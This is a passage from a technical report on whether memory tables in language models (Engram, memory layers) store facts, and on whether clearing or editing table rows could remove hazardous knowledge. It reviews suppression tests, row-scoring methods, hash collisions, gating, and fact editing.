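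In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan applied the idea to about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer of a one-billion-parameter model, all articles shared 500 neurons, and each article also used 100 of another 8,000. To make the model forget an article, the developer turns off that article's 100 neurons in each layer. The model then lost most facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the article.

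The method suits a publisher who wants to withdraw one article, but it is less suited to hazardous knowledge. A fact that appears in many documents stays in the shared neurons by design, although Roland and colleagues describe the method as isolating individual facts. To isolate a dangerous subject, a developer would have to group all the documents on it as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues tested this kind of grouping with the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' sinks turned off, the model relearned the text no faster than a model that had never seen it, whereas ten training steps reversed unlearning with NPO.

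Forgetting many separate articles is harder if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then switch any neurons back on. The developer would have to set the neurons to zero permanently, and each neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles. Since each article's subset of neurons is random, erasing the subsets for 55 articles would destroy about half of the neurons in the pool.

### Reserving table rows for hazardous text

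GRAM's modules are small feed-forward networks, not lookup tables. An active module processes the running state at every token, including information attention brought from earlier in the text. A hashed n-gram table responds only to the last few tokens, so GRAM's results don't show that routing would work with a table.

To try this, a developer would first need rows that only hazardous text can change. An ordinary hashed table has none, because "viral protein" selects the same rows in a vaccine textbook as in a weapons manual. The developer could add a second table and train it only on labelled hazardous documents. *EngramEdit* (2026) does something similar when editing a finished model. It leaves the original tables fixed and stores a separate vector for each edited n-gram under its exact tokens, which prevents collisions. A memory layer might be simpler to adapt, because the developer could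 set aside a block of its rows and restrict lookups for hazardous documents to that block.

The backbone would also have to stay frozen during training on much of the hazardous text, as in GRAM. That might prevent the backbone from learning the material instead of the table, as happened in the Metis models. But some of what a virology paper teaches depends on sentences far back in the text, and an n-gram row can't respond to them. With the backbone frozen, the model would learn that part poorly or not at all. A developer could accept this if the only goal were to remove the knowledge, but not if they also wanted a capable version for vetted laboratories.

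Absorption would probably be weaker too. The second table could absorb knowledge from phrases that an unlabelled document shares with labelled ones, but new wording would select rows that contain nothing about the subject.

The closest existing work is *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), which trains a model together with a large bank of memory parameters arranged in four levels. The model uses the parameters at the deepest level about 65,000 times less often than its main parameters, and the texts that update the deepest parameters are more similar to one another. This should help rare knowledge collect at that level. However, the design sorts text by how specialized it is rather than how hazardous, and it does not keep rare knowledge out of the main parameters.

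Nobody appears to have tested reserved rows for hazardous text. A first experiment could repeat GRAM's 100-million-parameter comparison with a reserved table in place of the modules, clear the table after training, and compare the resulting model with one never trained on the hazardous text.

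## Does the memory table hold the facts?

The most direct check is a suppression test, which switches the table off at run time to see which questions the model can still answer. Cheng and colleagues ran one on Engram by setting the table's output to zero and leaving the backbone unchanged. The model kept between 29% and 44% of its usual score on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the passage provided.

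Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the "primary repository for parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge stored in a model's parameters. However, they note that the model always had its table during training, so removing it gives the later layers internal states unlike any they were trained on. Part of the lost score may therefore come from this disruption rather than from missing facts. Because of this noise, they concentrate on factual knowledge and reading comprehension, the two extremes, where the results were clearest.

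### A matched model without a table

In the same paper, Cheng and colleagues also trained a model with no table, which provides a second test of the conclusion. They used the same text and the same amount of computation per token. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters. In the model with the table, 5.7 billion of them are in Engram. The other model uses those parameters for extra experts, so it has 72 in each layer instead of 55.

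A model can store facts nearly as well without a memory table. The model without one scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, against 50.7 for the Engram model, which has one. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people, books and places, the scores were 19.2 and 19.4. With its table switched off, the Engram model would score about 15 on TriviaQA (29% of 50.7), less than half the 33.0 that a much smaller model with 4.1 billion parameters reached after training on the same text.

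*Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, November 2026) found the same pattern in much smaller models. Kocur trained models on Polish texts printed before 1918, with and without a hashed n-gram table called Chorus. He tested them on 688 questions by checking whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than every other answer in its group. Guessing would be right about once in 47 to 72 questions.

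| Model and test | With its table | Same model, table off | Separate model trained without a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engram, 26.7 billion parameters, TriviaQA | 50.7 | about 15 | 48.8 |
| Chorus, 107-million-parameter backbone, fact quiz | 21.1 | 4.5 | 16.1 |
| Chorus, 349-million-parameter backbone, fact quiz | 24.0 | 6.7 | 23.3 |

The comparison differs slightly between the two studies because Kocur adds the table to the backbone, so his models without a table have fewer parameters in total. Even so, the largest of them stored almost as many facts as its counterpart with a table.

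So a backbone can learn most of these facts by itself, but it comes to depend on a table when the two are trained together. The drop in a suppression test measures this dependence, not the amount of knowledge in the table.

### A store of facts or an identifier of names

The dependence has two possible explanations. On the store reading, the rows for "Kilimanjaro" contain the information that it is in Tanzania, and the backbone never learned this well because the table predicted it first and left little error to learn from. On the identifier reading, the rows only identify what the text is about, and the backbone supplies the facts. Without the rows, the backbone still contains the facts but lacks the signal that they are relevant.

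The simplified case with two possible answers, "Tanzania" and "Kenya", shows why a suppression test can't separate the two. Let $s$ be the model's score for "Tanzania", which it converts into a probability by $1/(1+e^{-s})$:

$$\text{store: } s = b + t, \qquad\qquad \text{identifier: } s = r \times f$$

In the store formula, $b$ and $t$ are the contributions of the backbone and the table. In the identifier formula, $r$ measures, from 0 to 1, how clearly the model has recognized the mountain, and $f$ is the strength of the fact in the backbone. If $b = 0$ and $t = 4$ in the store formula, or $r = 1$ and $f = 4$ in the identifier formula, the score is 4 and the probability of "Tanzania" is 0.98. Switching off the table sets $t$ or $r$ to zero, and the probability falls to 0.5 in both cases.

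But on the identifier reading, $f$ is still 4. If a user asks about "Africa's highest mountain" and the backbone recognizes the description, $r$ goes back to 1 and the answer returns to full strength. Clearing the rows would therefore delete the fact on the store reading, but on the identifier reading it would remove only the model's ability to recognize one name.

Some of Cheng and colleagues' other results fit the identifier reading well. They reproduce an example from earlier research in which an ordinary model processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". The state at "Wales" stands for the country in the first layers, a royal title by the fourth and fifth, and Diana herself only at the sixth. A table can supply the whole name at the second layer. When Cheng and colleagues compared internal states at the ends of names, the Engram model's fifth layer was most similar to about the twelfth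 layer of the model without a table.

The benchmark gains also suggest that Engram does more than store facts. If storing facts were its main effect, scores on factual tests should have risen most. The factual tests TriviaQA and PopQA rose by 1.9 and 0.2 points, while BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 50.9 to 55.9. ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, rose from 70.1 to 73.8, and MMLU, which mixes knowledge and reasoning, rose from 57.4 to 60.4. Cheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to the early layers no longer having to piece names together, which leaves more layers for reasoning.

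These gains could also be explained by the table storing facts. If facts moved into the table, the experts had room to learn other things, so reasoning could improve while the total number of known facts stayed about the same. The matched comparison only shows that 5.7 billion parameters of table and 5.7 billion parameters of experts contribute about equally to trivia performance.

The identifier reading has a precedent in ordinary models. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes single feed-forward units in Qwen2.5-7B, called entity cells, that each respond to one particular person or thing. Reversing the sign of a cell's output made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but it wrote as fluently as before and still recalled facts about other entities. For many entities, activating the cell at a placeholder word that named nobody led the model to recall facts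 about that entity. If an ordinary backbone retrieves facts through a single unit in this way, a table row could come to serve the same function.

An experiment with substitute rows could separate the readings:

1. Choose people or places about which the model answers many questions correctly with the table on and few with it off.
2. Freeze the whole model. At each chosen name, replace the table's usual output with a new vector, and train only that vector, using half of the known facts about the entity.
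3. Ask about the other half.

If the table stores the facts, the other facts were in the old rows and should stay missing, because the new vector was never trained on them. If the rows only identify the entity, the new vector just has to point the backbone to the right one, and the other facts should return. The facts used for training must not help the model guess the facts being tested, as a mountain's continent would help it guess the country. The researcher would also need to test entities the model never knew, as a control, to measure how many answers a new vector makes easier to guess. The result might well fall between the two predictions, and the share of facts that returned would then be an estimate of how much the backbone holds. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a memory table.

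### Suppression tests on released models

In October 2026, two groups working on compressing memory tables also zeroed the tables of released models as a baseline. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested all three released models described earlier. Each cell gives the score with the memory table, then without it. Natural Questions consists of factual questions people typed into a search engine, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

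| Model | PopQA | Natural Questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 43.2 → 30.4 | 88.2 → 82.2 | 96.4 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 42.4 → 37.6 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 26.2 → 10.4 | 80.8 → 28.5 | 90.8 → 13.0 |

DeepSeek's model behaves much as Cheng and colleagues would predict, losing over half of its PopQA score but almost none of its mathematics score. Qwen's model loses more than DeepSeek's on mathematics (4.6 points against 0.6) but less on the other three tests. LongCat's scores collapse on every test, and its MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. LongCat mixes the table's rows into the input of the first layer without a gate, so zeroing them corrupts everything the backbone receives. Its loss in mathematics therefore doesn't show that the table stores arithmetic.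 A large loss of factual accuracy is evidence that a table stores facts only if the model's other abilities survive the zeroing.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the DeepSeek and Qwen models with different prompts and larger sets of questions. DeepSeek's PopQA score fell from 52.4 to 15.6, a bigger drop than Han and colleagues measured, so the size of the effect depends on the prompts and questions used. The answers stayed well formed but gave the wrong facts. On TriviaQA, the same model kept 83% of its score (82.8 to 68.4), while the Engram research model had kept 29%. The Qwen model kept 87% of its score on TriviaQA and 67% on PopQA.

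The backbones of these two models therefore rely little on their tables for common facts. The tables matter most for obscure ones. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compressed each number in DeepSeek's table from about eight bits to about one, which makes the rows less precise without removing them. Accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia views, and by 1.5 points on the quarter whose subjects had the most.

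One of their examples is the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" The model correctly answers Anthony Burgess with the full table and wrongly answers Ellen Gilchrist with the blurred one. In the plotted part of the model, the gate was nearly shut (0.035) at "The" and wider open (0.20 to 0.26) at the three fragments of "Pianoplayers". The pattern held across 4,000 questions. Chen and colleagues also estimated how much each lookup contributes to the model's state, taking into account the gate and the size of the row. Among the 2-gram lookups at the earlier of DeepSeek's two table layers, rows that appeared over 1,000 times in a 115-million-token sample made up 32% of lookups but only 3.8% of the estimated contribution. Rows that never appeared in the sample made up 14% of lookups and 23% of the estimated contribution.

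Apple's study of memory banks, *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, suggests why rare facts would end up in a table. According to the paper, a network often forgets rare information because later training on other subjects changes the same parameters, and seldom-used parameters are partly shielded from this. The table rows for an unusual name are partly shielded too, since training changes them only when that name or another phrase that shares a row with it appears. A well-known fact appears often enough for the backbone to learn it anyway.

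The model's dependence on the table for rare names doesn't show whether the table stores facts or only identifies names, because a table that only identified names would also be most useful for rare ones. A model has read "Kilimanjaro" thousands of times and can probably recognize it without help, but it has had little practice joining "Pian", "opl" and "ayers" into the title of a novel.

How much zeroing the table suppresses a hazardous fact may depend largely on how obscure the fact is. A property of a well-studied pathogen may appear in thousands of papers, and zeroing the table might barely affect the model's recall of it. What the model knows about an obscure compound with an unusual name might depend almost completely on the table. None of these suppression tests included a benchmark of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP. Because DeepSeek has published its model's weights, an outside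 group could run WMDP on it with the table zeroed and compare the drop in score with the drop on ordinary biology and chemistry questions.

### A table the model did not use

A table can also end up holding nothing useful, as happened in the two Metis-1.6 models. Their gates closed almost completely during training, as described earlier. The larger model, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters, not counting a table of 1.77 billion. According to *Think Twice*, deleting the table changed the model's error on ordinary prose from 0.733898 to 0.733894 bits per byte. On a sample of the text used to turn the model into an assistant, Logos did very slightly better without the table. The developer removed the tables before releasing the models, which made the Logos download about 15% smaller.

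*Think Twice* attributes the closed gates to early layers doing the same work as the table and to noise from hash collisions. The first two layers of both models contain small filters that combine each token with the three before it. Collisions were common because each hash head had only about 1.7 million rows for 805 billion tokens of training text. Each head in DeepSeek's model has about 16 million rows.

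A difference in the gates may have made the noise more harmful. Engram's gate compares the running state with a key computed from the retrieved rows, so it can open for a useful lookup and close for a bad one. The Metis gate compares the running state with a learned vector that is the same for every lookup, so it can't respond to what the rows contain. If most lookups are noisy, the least harmful gate value is close to zero.

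The speed of learning may also have mattered. Cheng and colleagues trained Engram's rows at five times the backbone's learning rate, while the Metis tables learned at only twice the base rate. A table that learns more slowly leaves more of the error for the backbone to learn from. No experiment isolates any of these causes. *Think Twice* also reports that a software mistake replaced the intended optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, throughout the original training. The paper makes all its conclusions about the architecture conditional on this mistake.

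The Metis result is consistent with the suppression tests on DeepSeek's model. It means that a developer has to test each trained model to find out whether its table holds facts, because the presence of a table in the design is not evidence that it does. The planned successor, Metis-1.7, has a 50-billion-parameter table intended for rare facts.

### How much of the backbone a table can replace

Memory layers have produced larger factual gains than Engram. Berges and colleagues attached tables of different sizes to a backbone of 1.3 billion parameters. The model's TriviaQA score rose from 32.6 without a table to 42.9 with a million rows, 51.2 with four million, 58.7 with 16 million and 62.1 with 64 million. Llama 2 7B, which was trained with ten times as much computation, scored 64.0. On questions about everyday physical situations, the largest table raised the score only from 72.7 to 77.3.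 With a backbone of 8 billion parameters and a table of 64 billion parameters, the TriviaQA score rose from 63.6 to 68.2.

The backbone stayed almost the same throughout the first experiment, apart from the few feed-forward layers that the memory layers replaced. About 30 of the 62.1 points are therefore hard to explain unless the answers depend on the table. The backbone could score the other 32.6 points alone, but Berges and colleagues did not report a suppression test to show whether it still can. They describe their evidence on factual accuracy as "high level".

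A model with about as many parameters, in the form of experts instead of a table, scored 31.5, far below the 42.9 of the model with the million-row table. But the expert model was a weak baseline. It scored slightly lower than the plain 1.3-billion-parameter model despite having nearly three times as many parameters. The larger gap is therefore not necessarily better evidence for tables than Engram's two-point advantage over experts.

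To find the best balance between experts and Engram, Cheng and colleagues took the parameters that a model leaves idle on any given token and divided them between the two in different proportions. Prediction error was lowest with about 20% to 25% of these parameters in the Engram table. When the table took up around 60%, too little was left for computation, and the model was only about as good as one with no table.

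Kocur quantified the trade-off by working out how large a plain model would have to be to predict held-out text as well as each model with a table. The tables in his main comparison had about as many parameters as the backbone. With such a table, a 16-million-parameter backbone matched a plain model 1.34 times its size. At 107 million the factor was 1.20, and at 349 million it was 1.16. In the largest of these models, each table parameter improved prediction as much as about 0.14 additional backbone parameters.

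For these figures, Kocur searched for the best learning rate separately for models with and without a table, because the best rate for one is often not the best for the other. This reduced the table's advantage by 34% to 54%. His results come from small models and one unusual collection of text, and they measure prediction error rather than knowledge of facts. They still suggest that a developer would need far more than one table parameter to replace each backbone parameter.

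Kocur's fact quiz also suggests that training choices affect how much a backbone depends on its table. He trained one 107-million-parameter backbone at a low learning rate with a table about a quarter of its size. That model answered 15.7% of the questions correctly with the table on and 11.6% with it off, while a plain model trained at the same rate scored 13.5%. The backbone had therefore learned nearly as much as it would have alone, and clearing its table would have removed little. Another model, which had a table as large as the backbone and was trained at the learning rate that gave the lowest error, scored 4.5% with its table off. Scores differed by up to 3.3 points between repeated training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, clearing the table may affect two models very differently even if they have the same backbone and the same kind of table.

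## Can the rows that hold a fact be found?

Switching off a whole table removes far more than one dangerous fact. To remove only that fact, a developer has to list the rows the model reads while recalling it, then work out which of them the answer depends on. The list is easy to get for either kind of table, but it is long, and most of its rows probably help with grammar or the subject in general.

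### Rows that a fact uses and ordinary text does not

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, developed a way to shorten the list for memory layers. They wanted to teach a finished model new facts without damaging old ones, so they looked for rows that the model reads often for the new fact and rarely for anything else. Their score is TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document:

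$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \ln\frac{N+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads row $i$ in text about the fact, $N$ is the number of batches of ordinary background text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches in which it reads row $i$ at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches of web text. Suppose the text about the fact produces 10,000 reads in total, and compare three rows:

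| Row | Reads for the fact | Background batches that use the row | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 9 | 0.02 × 4.61 = 0.092 |
| B | 400 | 500 | 0.04 × 0.69 = 0.028 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 × 0 = 0 |

The model reads row C most often, but it does so for all text, so row C's score is zero. Row A has the highest score.

The test model had 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers, with a table of one million rows in place of the twelfth feed-forward layer. Lin and colleagues turned 1,000 trivia questions into statements and taught the model one at a time, using a batch of paraphrases for each. At each training step, they changed only the 500 rows with the highest TF-IDF scores and froze everything else. The model learned the facts, and its score on Natural Questions, which it was not being taught, fell by 11%. Retraining the whole model to the same level of learning cut that score by 89%,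 and LoRA cut it by 71%. Choosing rows only by how often they were read did more damage than choosing them by TF-IDF, especially when few rows could change.

They also listed the rows that the model read for a question and for every paraphrase of its answer. There were typically 100 to 500 of these shared rows, many of them read at the ends of names. The model could often learn the answer with far fewer:

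| Fact | Rows shared by all wordings | Rows changed per step to learn the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned | 477 | 25 |
| The name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| The first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

Some of the shared rows are not specific to the fact, because Lin and colleagues did not exclude the rows that ordinary text also uses. The selection can also differ between steps, so the total number of rows changed may be higher than the last column suggests.

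To find the rows that hold hazardous biological knowledge, a developer would need background text about harmless biology, close enough to the dangerous material to show which rows the two share. If the background were general web text, a row that helps with all of virology would score high because it is rarely used in web text, and clearing it would damage the model's knowledge of ordinary virology too.

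### Later versions of the score

Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, made two changes in April 2026. They put memory layers into a model that had been trained without them, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, by replacing three of its feed-forward layers. They also tried a different score, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

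$$\text{score}(i) = p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is row $i$'s share of the reads in the new text and $q_i$ is its share in the background. The results were mixed. TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better when the model was learning TriviaQA facts, and the KL score did better with documents from SimpleQA, another factual test.

In May, the same group estimated $q_i$ from individual reads instead of from the number of background batches that use a row. The TF-IDF and KL scores can then differ sharply. For example, suppose the model reads a row once in every background batch of 10,000 reads, but 200 times in 10,000 reads about the new fact. The row's TF-IDF score is zero because every background batch uses it, but its KL score is 0.02 × ln 200, or about 0.11.

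Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared the two scores in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They added memory layers beside a model's original feed-forward layers, then trained the model on medical exam questions. Exam accuracy rose from 34.4% to 36.9% with the KL score, but only to 34.6% with TF-IDF. In a variant that could also adjust the strength of the memory layers, the model learned slightly more with the KL score than with TF-IDF, but its TriviaQA accuracy ended up lower, at 22.3% against 24.5%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the heavily read rows favored by the KL score may also hold factual knowledge. This is weak evidence, because the difference in TriviaQA accuracy is only a little larger than the variation between training runs. Still, the two scores pick different rows, so a developer's choice of score would affect which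 rows were cleared.

### Writing a new fact and finding an old one

These experiments identify rows where a developer can write a new fact, but they do not establish where the model stored a fact it learned in pretraining. A row could be a good place to write because the model reads it for every wording of the question, even if its old contents had nothing to do with the answer. Research on ordinary networks has already found that a successful edit at some location is poor evidence that the fact was there before.

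The two follow-up papers are even less informative about facts learned in pretraining, because their memory layers did not exist then and their rows could not have stored anything. When Gupta and colleagues replaced three feed-forward layers instead of adding to them, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points, as one would expect if the discarded layers had helped recall facts.

The low rate of forgetting is more encouraging, because it suggests that a developer could alter the highest-scoring rows without much harm to other knowledge. However, Lin and colleagues did not test whether clearing those rows removes facts. A researcher could test this by picking facts that a memory-layer model already knows, clearing the 25, 100 or 500 highest-scoring rows for each, and checking whether the model loses those facts and keeps related ones.

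A row's contents are much easier to identify when researchers can observe what is written to it. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a memory layer that writes to its table while reading a prompt, so each row can be traced to particular tokens. In one test, the model had to find a six-digit number hidden in a long text. Most of the rows it retrieved contained the right digits, and these outweighed the few that were wrong.

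A developer could keep a similar log during pretraining, since each document changes only the rows that the model reads while processing it. The log would be hard to use because, at 128 reads per token, training on a trillion tokens would read each of a million rows 128 million times on average. The log might show that a row changed while the model trained on a paper about nerve agents, but also while it trained on a very large number of other documents.

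### Computing the rows for a phrase

In a hashed n-gram table, the hash formulas identify the rows for a phrase without running the model. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, used this to write invented personal facts, such as the name of a user's cardiologist, into small Engram models. The formulas gave about 16 rows for each phrase, and he changed only those. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that the model's internal state remained identical at every position except the one where the phrase ended. Error on unrelated text rose by 0.00005 bits per byte, compared with 1.784 after LoRA training on the same facts.

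The edit is precise because the model can read a changed row only if the text contains a phrase that leads to it. But the edit failed when Li wrote it into the wrong layer, so a developer has to know which of a model's tables to edit as well as which rows a phrase selects. Like the work on memory layers, this method writes new facts.

The list of rows for a name is not entirely fixed, because an n-gram often includes words outside the name. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads 48 rows per token, so it reads 144 for the three fragments of "Pianoplayers". Only three of the n-grams, "Pian opl", "opl ayers" and "Pian opl ayers", lie entirely within that word, and at 16 rows each they account for 48 of the 144. The other 96 depend on the words before the name, so they change if a user puts "Burgess's" in front of it.

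A single-token name has no rows of its own in this design, because even the shortest n-gram includes the token before it. If a toxin's name were one token, the developer would have to list the name with every token likely to precede it, such as "of" or "the".

### Hash collisions

Phrases also share rows. According to *Think Twice*, the larger Metis-1.6 model had eight tables for 3-grams, each with about 1.73 million rows, although the model learned to ignore its tables. If the training text contained 100 million distinct 3-grams, a figure assumed here for illustration, each row would be shared by about 58 of them.

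Now suppose a developer clears the rows for 10,000 hazardous 3-grams. In each table, that removes about 10,000 of the 1.73 million rows, or 0.58%. The chance that a harmless 3-gram loses at least one of its eight rows is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10{,}000}{1{,}730{,}000}\right)^{8} \approx 0.045$$

Clearing the rows would damage about 4.5% of the harmless 3-grams, or 4.5 million. Most of these would lose one of their eight rows. About 90,000 would lose two or more, and almost certainly none would lose all eight. The share damaged depends on the size of the tables and the number of rows cleared, not on how many 3-grams the text contains. With DeepSeek's tables of about 16 million rows each, the share would be about 0.5% at each table layer.

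These figures count each phrase once, however often it appears. Training changes a shared row whenever any of its phrases appears, so the most common phrase usually has the most influence on what the row contains. If a rare hazardous phrase shares a row with a common harmless one, clearing that row may damage what the model knows about the harmless phrase while removing little hazardous knowledge.

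The calculation also assumes that the hash spreads phrases evenly. Liu and colleagues found that collisions between 2-grams jump when the number of rows is close to a multiple of the vocabulary size. In the formula described earlier, with 1,000 tokens and exactly 5,000 rows, raising the previous token's number by 5 adds 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 to the number being divided, which leaves the remainder unchanged. So 200 different previous tokens would lead to the same row. A developer should count the actual collisions in the model before clearing any rows.

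One way to avoid the collateral damage is to cancel the output for a hazardous phrase with a separately stored vector, as *EngramEdit* does. This leaves other phrases that share the same rows unchanged. But the original rows would still be in the file, so this method suits a model that the developer hosts better than one whose weights are public.

Another option is to prevent collisions before training. Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, gave each of the 100,000 most frequent 2-grams and 3-grams its own row and left the rest in ordinary hashed tables. In a small model trained on about 82 million tokens, this changed the prediction error from 4.481 to 4.480, well within the variation between runs, and slowed training by 11% to 12%. The experiment was about performance, and it suggests that private rows need not make a model worse. A developer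 could instead reserve them for a list of hazardous phrases. The list would have to be ready before training, and the backbone could still learn the same facts.

### What the gates show

Once a developer has a list of candidate rows, the gates are an obvious way to narrow it down, since a nearly closed gate means that the rows contributed little at that point in the text. The estimate that Chen and colleagues used for each lookup's contribution is

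$$I = G \times \tau \times \lVert e \rVert^2$$

$G$ is the sum of the squared gates over the four copies of the running state, $\tau$ measures how strongly the layer amplifies rows from that table, and $\lVert e \rVert^2$ is the squared size of the row. The estimate was built for deciding which rows to store precisely, but it could also rank the rows behind a hazardous answer. On PopQA questions, the top 1% of lookups at DeepSeek's later table layer accounted for 54% of the total, so the ranking might narrow the candidates to a short list.

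The developer would have to compute the gate value $G$ for each prompt, because a row that looks unimportant on average may matter a great deal in one sentence. At that layer, the rows for "a good" had a gate value of 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason", a 57-fold difference. For a typical row, the gate value was about four times as high for lookups near the top of its range as for those near the bottom.

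Gate values are also hard to compare between models, or even within one. Engram computes eight gates for every token, and only some of them follow a readable pattern. In Zheng and colleagues' Lngram, the gate values were highest at "Great" in "Alexander the Great" and at "Wales" in "The Princess of Wales", much as in Engram, but they were only 0.085 and 0.077, so a developer who treated any gate below 0.1 as closed would have missed both.

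An open gate does not mean the lookup helped. In his small model, Lin found an average prediction error of 5.28 where the gate was above 0.8 and 3.90 where it was between 0.2 and 0.4. The gate might just open at words that are hard to predict, since he did not measure the error at the same positions with the memory off. But 76% of the positions with the widest gates ended in a common n-gram, whereas in DeepSeek's model the gates open widest at rare names. Lin thinks the gates learned to open at common phrases early in training, when those phrases were easier to predict, and did not adjust later.

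*Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an Engram module in a model that generates images piece by piece. The tests included swapping in mismatched or random memory contents and training a separate model with a table of fixed random noise. The table's learned contents mattered little, and most of the module's effect came from the extra pathway it added to the network. DeepSeek's language model clearly does depend on what its rows contain, since its factual scores fall when the rows are blanked, but an open gate alone could not have shown this.

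A better check is to blank candidate rows and see whether the answer changes, which applies the logic of causal tracing to the table. DeepSeek's model reads 480 rows for a ten-token question. The eight rows for one n-gram at one layer can probably compensate for one another, so it makes sense to blank them together, which leaves 60 groups to test. This is much less work than searching the thousands of feed-forward units in every layer of an ordinary network. Two n-grams might each be enough to produce the answer. Blanking either one alone would then change nothing, so the developer would also need to test combinations.

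### Gates for parts of a row

A single gate scales everything the model has looked up by the same amount, which is awkward when a phrase has several meanings. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, give the example of "the bank", which could be a financial institution or the side of a river. Their design builds the output for each phrase from a shared dictionary of vectors:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, z_j\, d_j$$

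The $d_j$ are the dictionary vectors, the $z_j$ are amounts the model looks up for the phrase, and each $\alpha_j$ is a separate gate that depends on the context. A penalty during training pushes most $z_j$ towards zero, so each phrase uses only a few dictionary vectors.

If one dictionary vector stood for toxicity, for example, a developer could see which phrases use it and remove it from all of them at once. This would change the output for every phrase that uses the vector, whether or not the phrase is hazardous. Nobody has shown that the vectors have such clear meanings. Yang and colleagues measured only performance and did not test whether a person could interpret the gates. With a 340-million-parameter backbone, their design predicted text better than Engram did. With a one-billion-parameter backbone, the two were almost equal, except that the new design was much better at finding details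 hidden in long texts.

### Findings about layers may not carry over

Much of what researchers know about finding facts in ordinary networks is specific to particular layers. For example, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. But a memory table may shift the stages of recall to different layers.

Cheng and colleagues looked for such a shift with a method called LogitLens, which converts the internal state after each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. They measured how far each prediction was from the model's final one. The Engram models' predictions were closer to their final form than those of the matched model without a table, especially in the early layers.

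A second method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares layers in two different models. The researcher runs both on the same set of names and, for each layer, makes a grid showing how similar the internal states are for every pair of names. With $K$ for the grid from one layer and $L$ for the grid from another,

$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\,\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

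where HSIC is a measure of how strongly two grids agree. The result is 1 if both layers group the names in the same way, even if the numbers inside the two models look nothing alike. For each Engram layer, Cheng and colleagues averaged the positions of the five most similar layers in the other model, giving more weight to closer matches. This is how they found that Engram's layer 5 corresponds to roughly layer 12.

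If an editing method works best at layer 12 of an ordinary model, layer 5 might be a better place to start in its Engram counterpart. This would only be a guess, because CKA compares how two layers represent names in general and does not locate any particular fact.

The shift probably also depends on where the table is. In a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues got the best results from a single table at layer 2, and the benefit shrank as they moved it deeper. Yang and colleagues found that their tables worked best in the middle of the network, and put them at layers 10 and 12 of 24. A developer would have to repeat the layer measurements for each new design before relying on a method that targets particular layers.

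## Does changing the rows change the answer in every wording?

A hashed n-gram table selects rows by the words in the text, so two questions about the same fact can read different rows. Li wrote personal facts into small Engram models by changing the rows for the last few words of a prompt such as "My favorite spice is", but the models did not apply the new fact to prompts that ended in other words, such as "I love the spice". He then wrote each fact again for every rewording he expected. In a test with 16 facts and four rewordings of each, the model gave the right answer 96.9% of the time.

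In *EngramEdit* (October 2026), Cai, Wei and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale. They changed thousands of facts, without altering the backbone, in LongCat-Flash-Lite, whose table learned its contents in ordinary pretraining. This is the most direct test so far of editing a pretrained model through its table.

### How EngramEdit changes a fact

One of the edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The method has four steps:

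1. The model writes four rewordings of the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The instructions ask it to vary the words just before the name, because those words affect which rows it will read.
2. With every parameter frozen, the editor adds a trial vector to the table's output at the last token of the name, using the same vector in all five wordings. The editor adjusts the vector until the model answers "English", much as ROME searches for a new feed-forward output.
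3. For each wording, the editor lists the 2-gram, 3-gram and 4-gram that end at that token.
4. The editor solves for one change per n-gram, so that the changes in each wording add up to roughly the trial vector.

The fourth step has to balance the wordings against each other and against unrelated text, since they share n-grams. With $u_j$ for the change to n-gram $j$, $G_p$ for the n-grams in wording $p$, and $\delta_p$ for the total change that wording needs, the editor minimizes

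$$\sum_p \Big\lVert \sum_{j \in G_p} u_j - \delta_p \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

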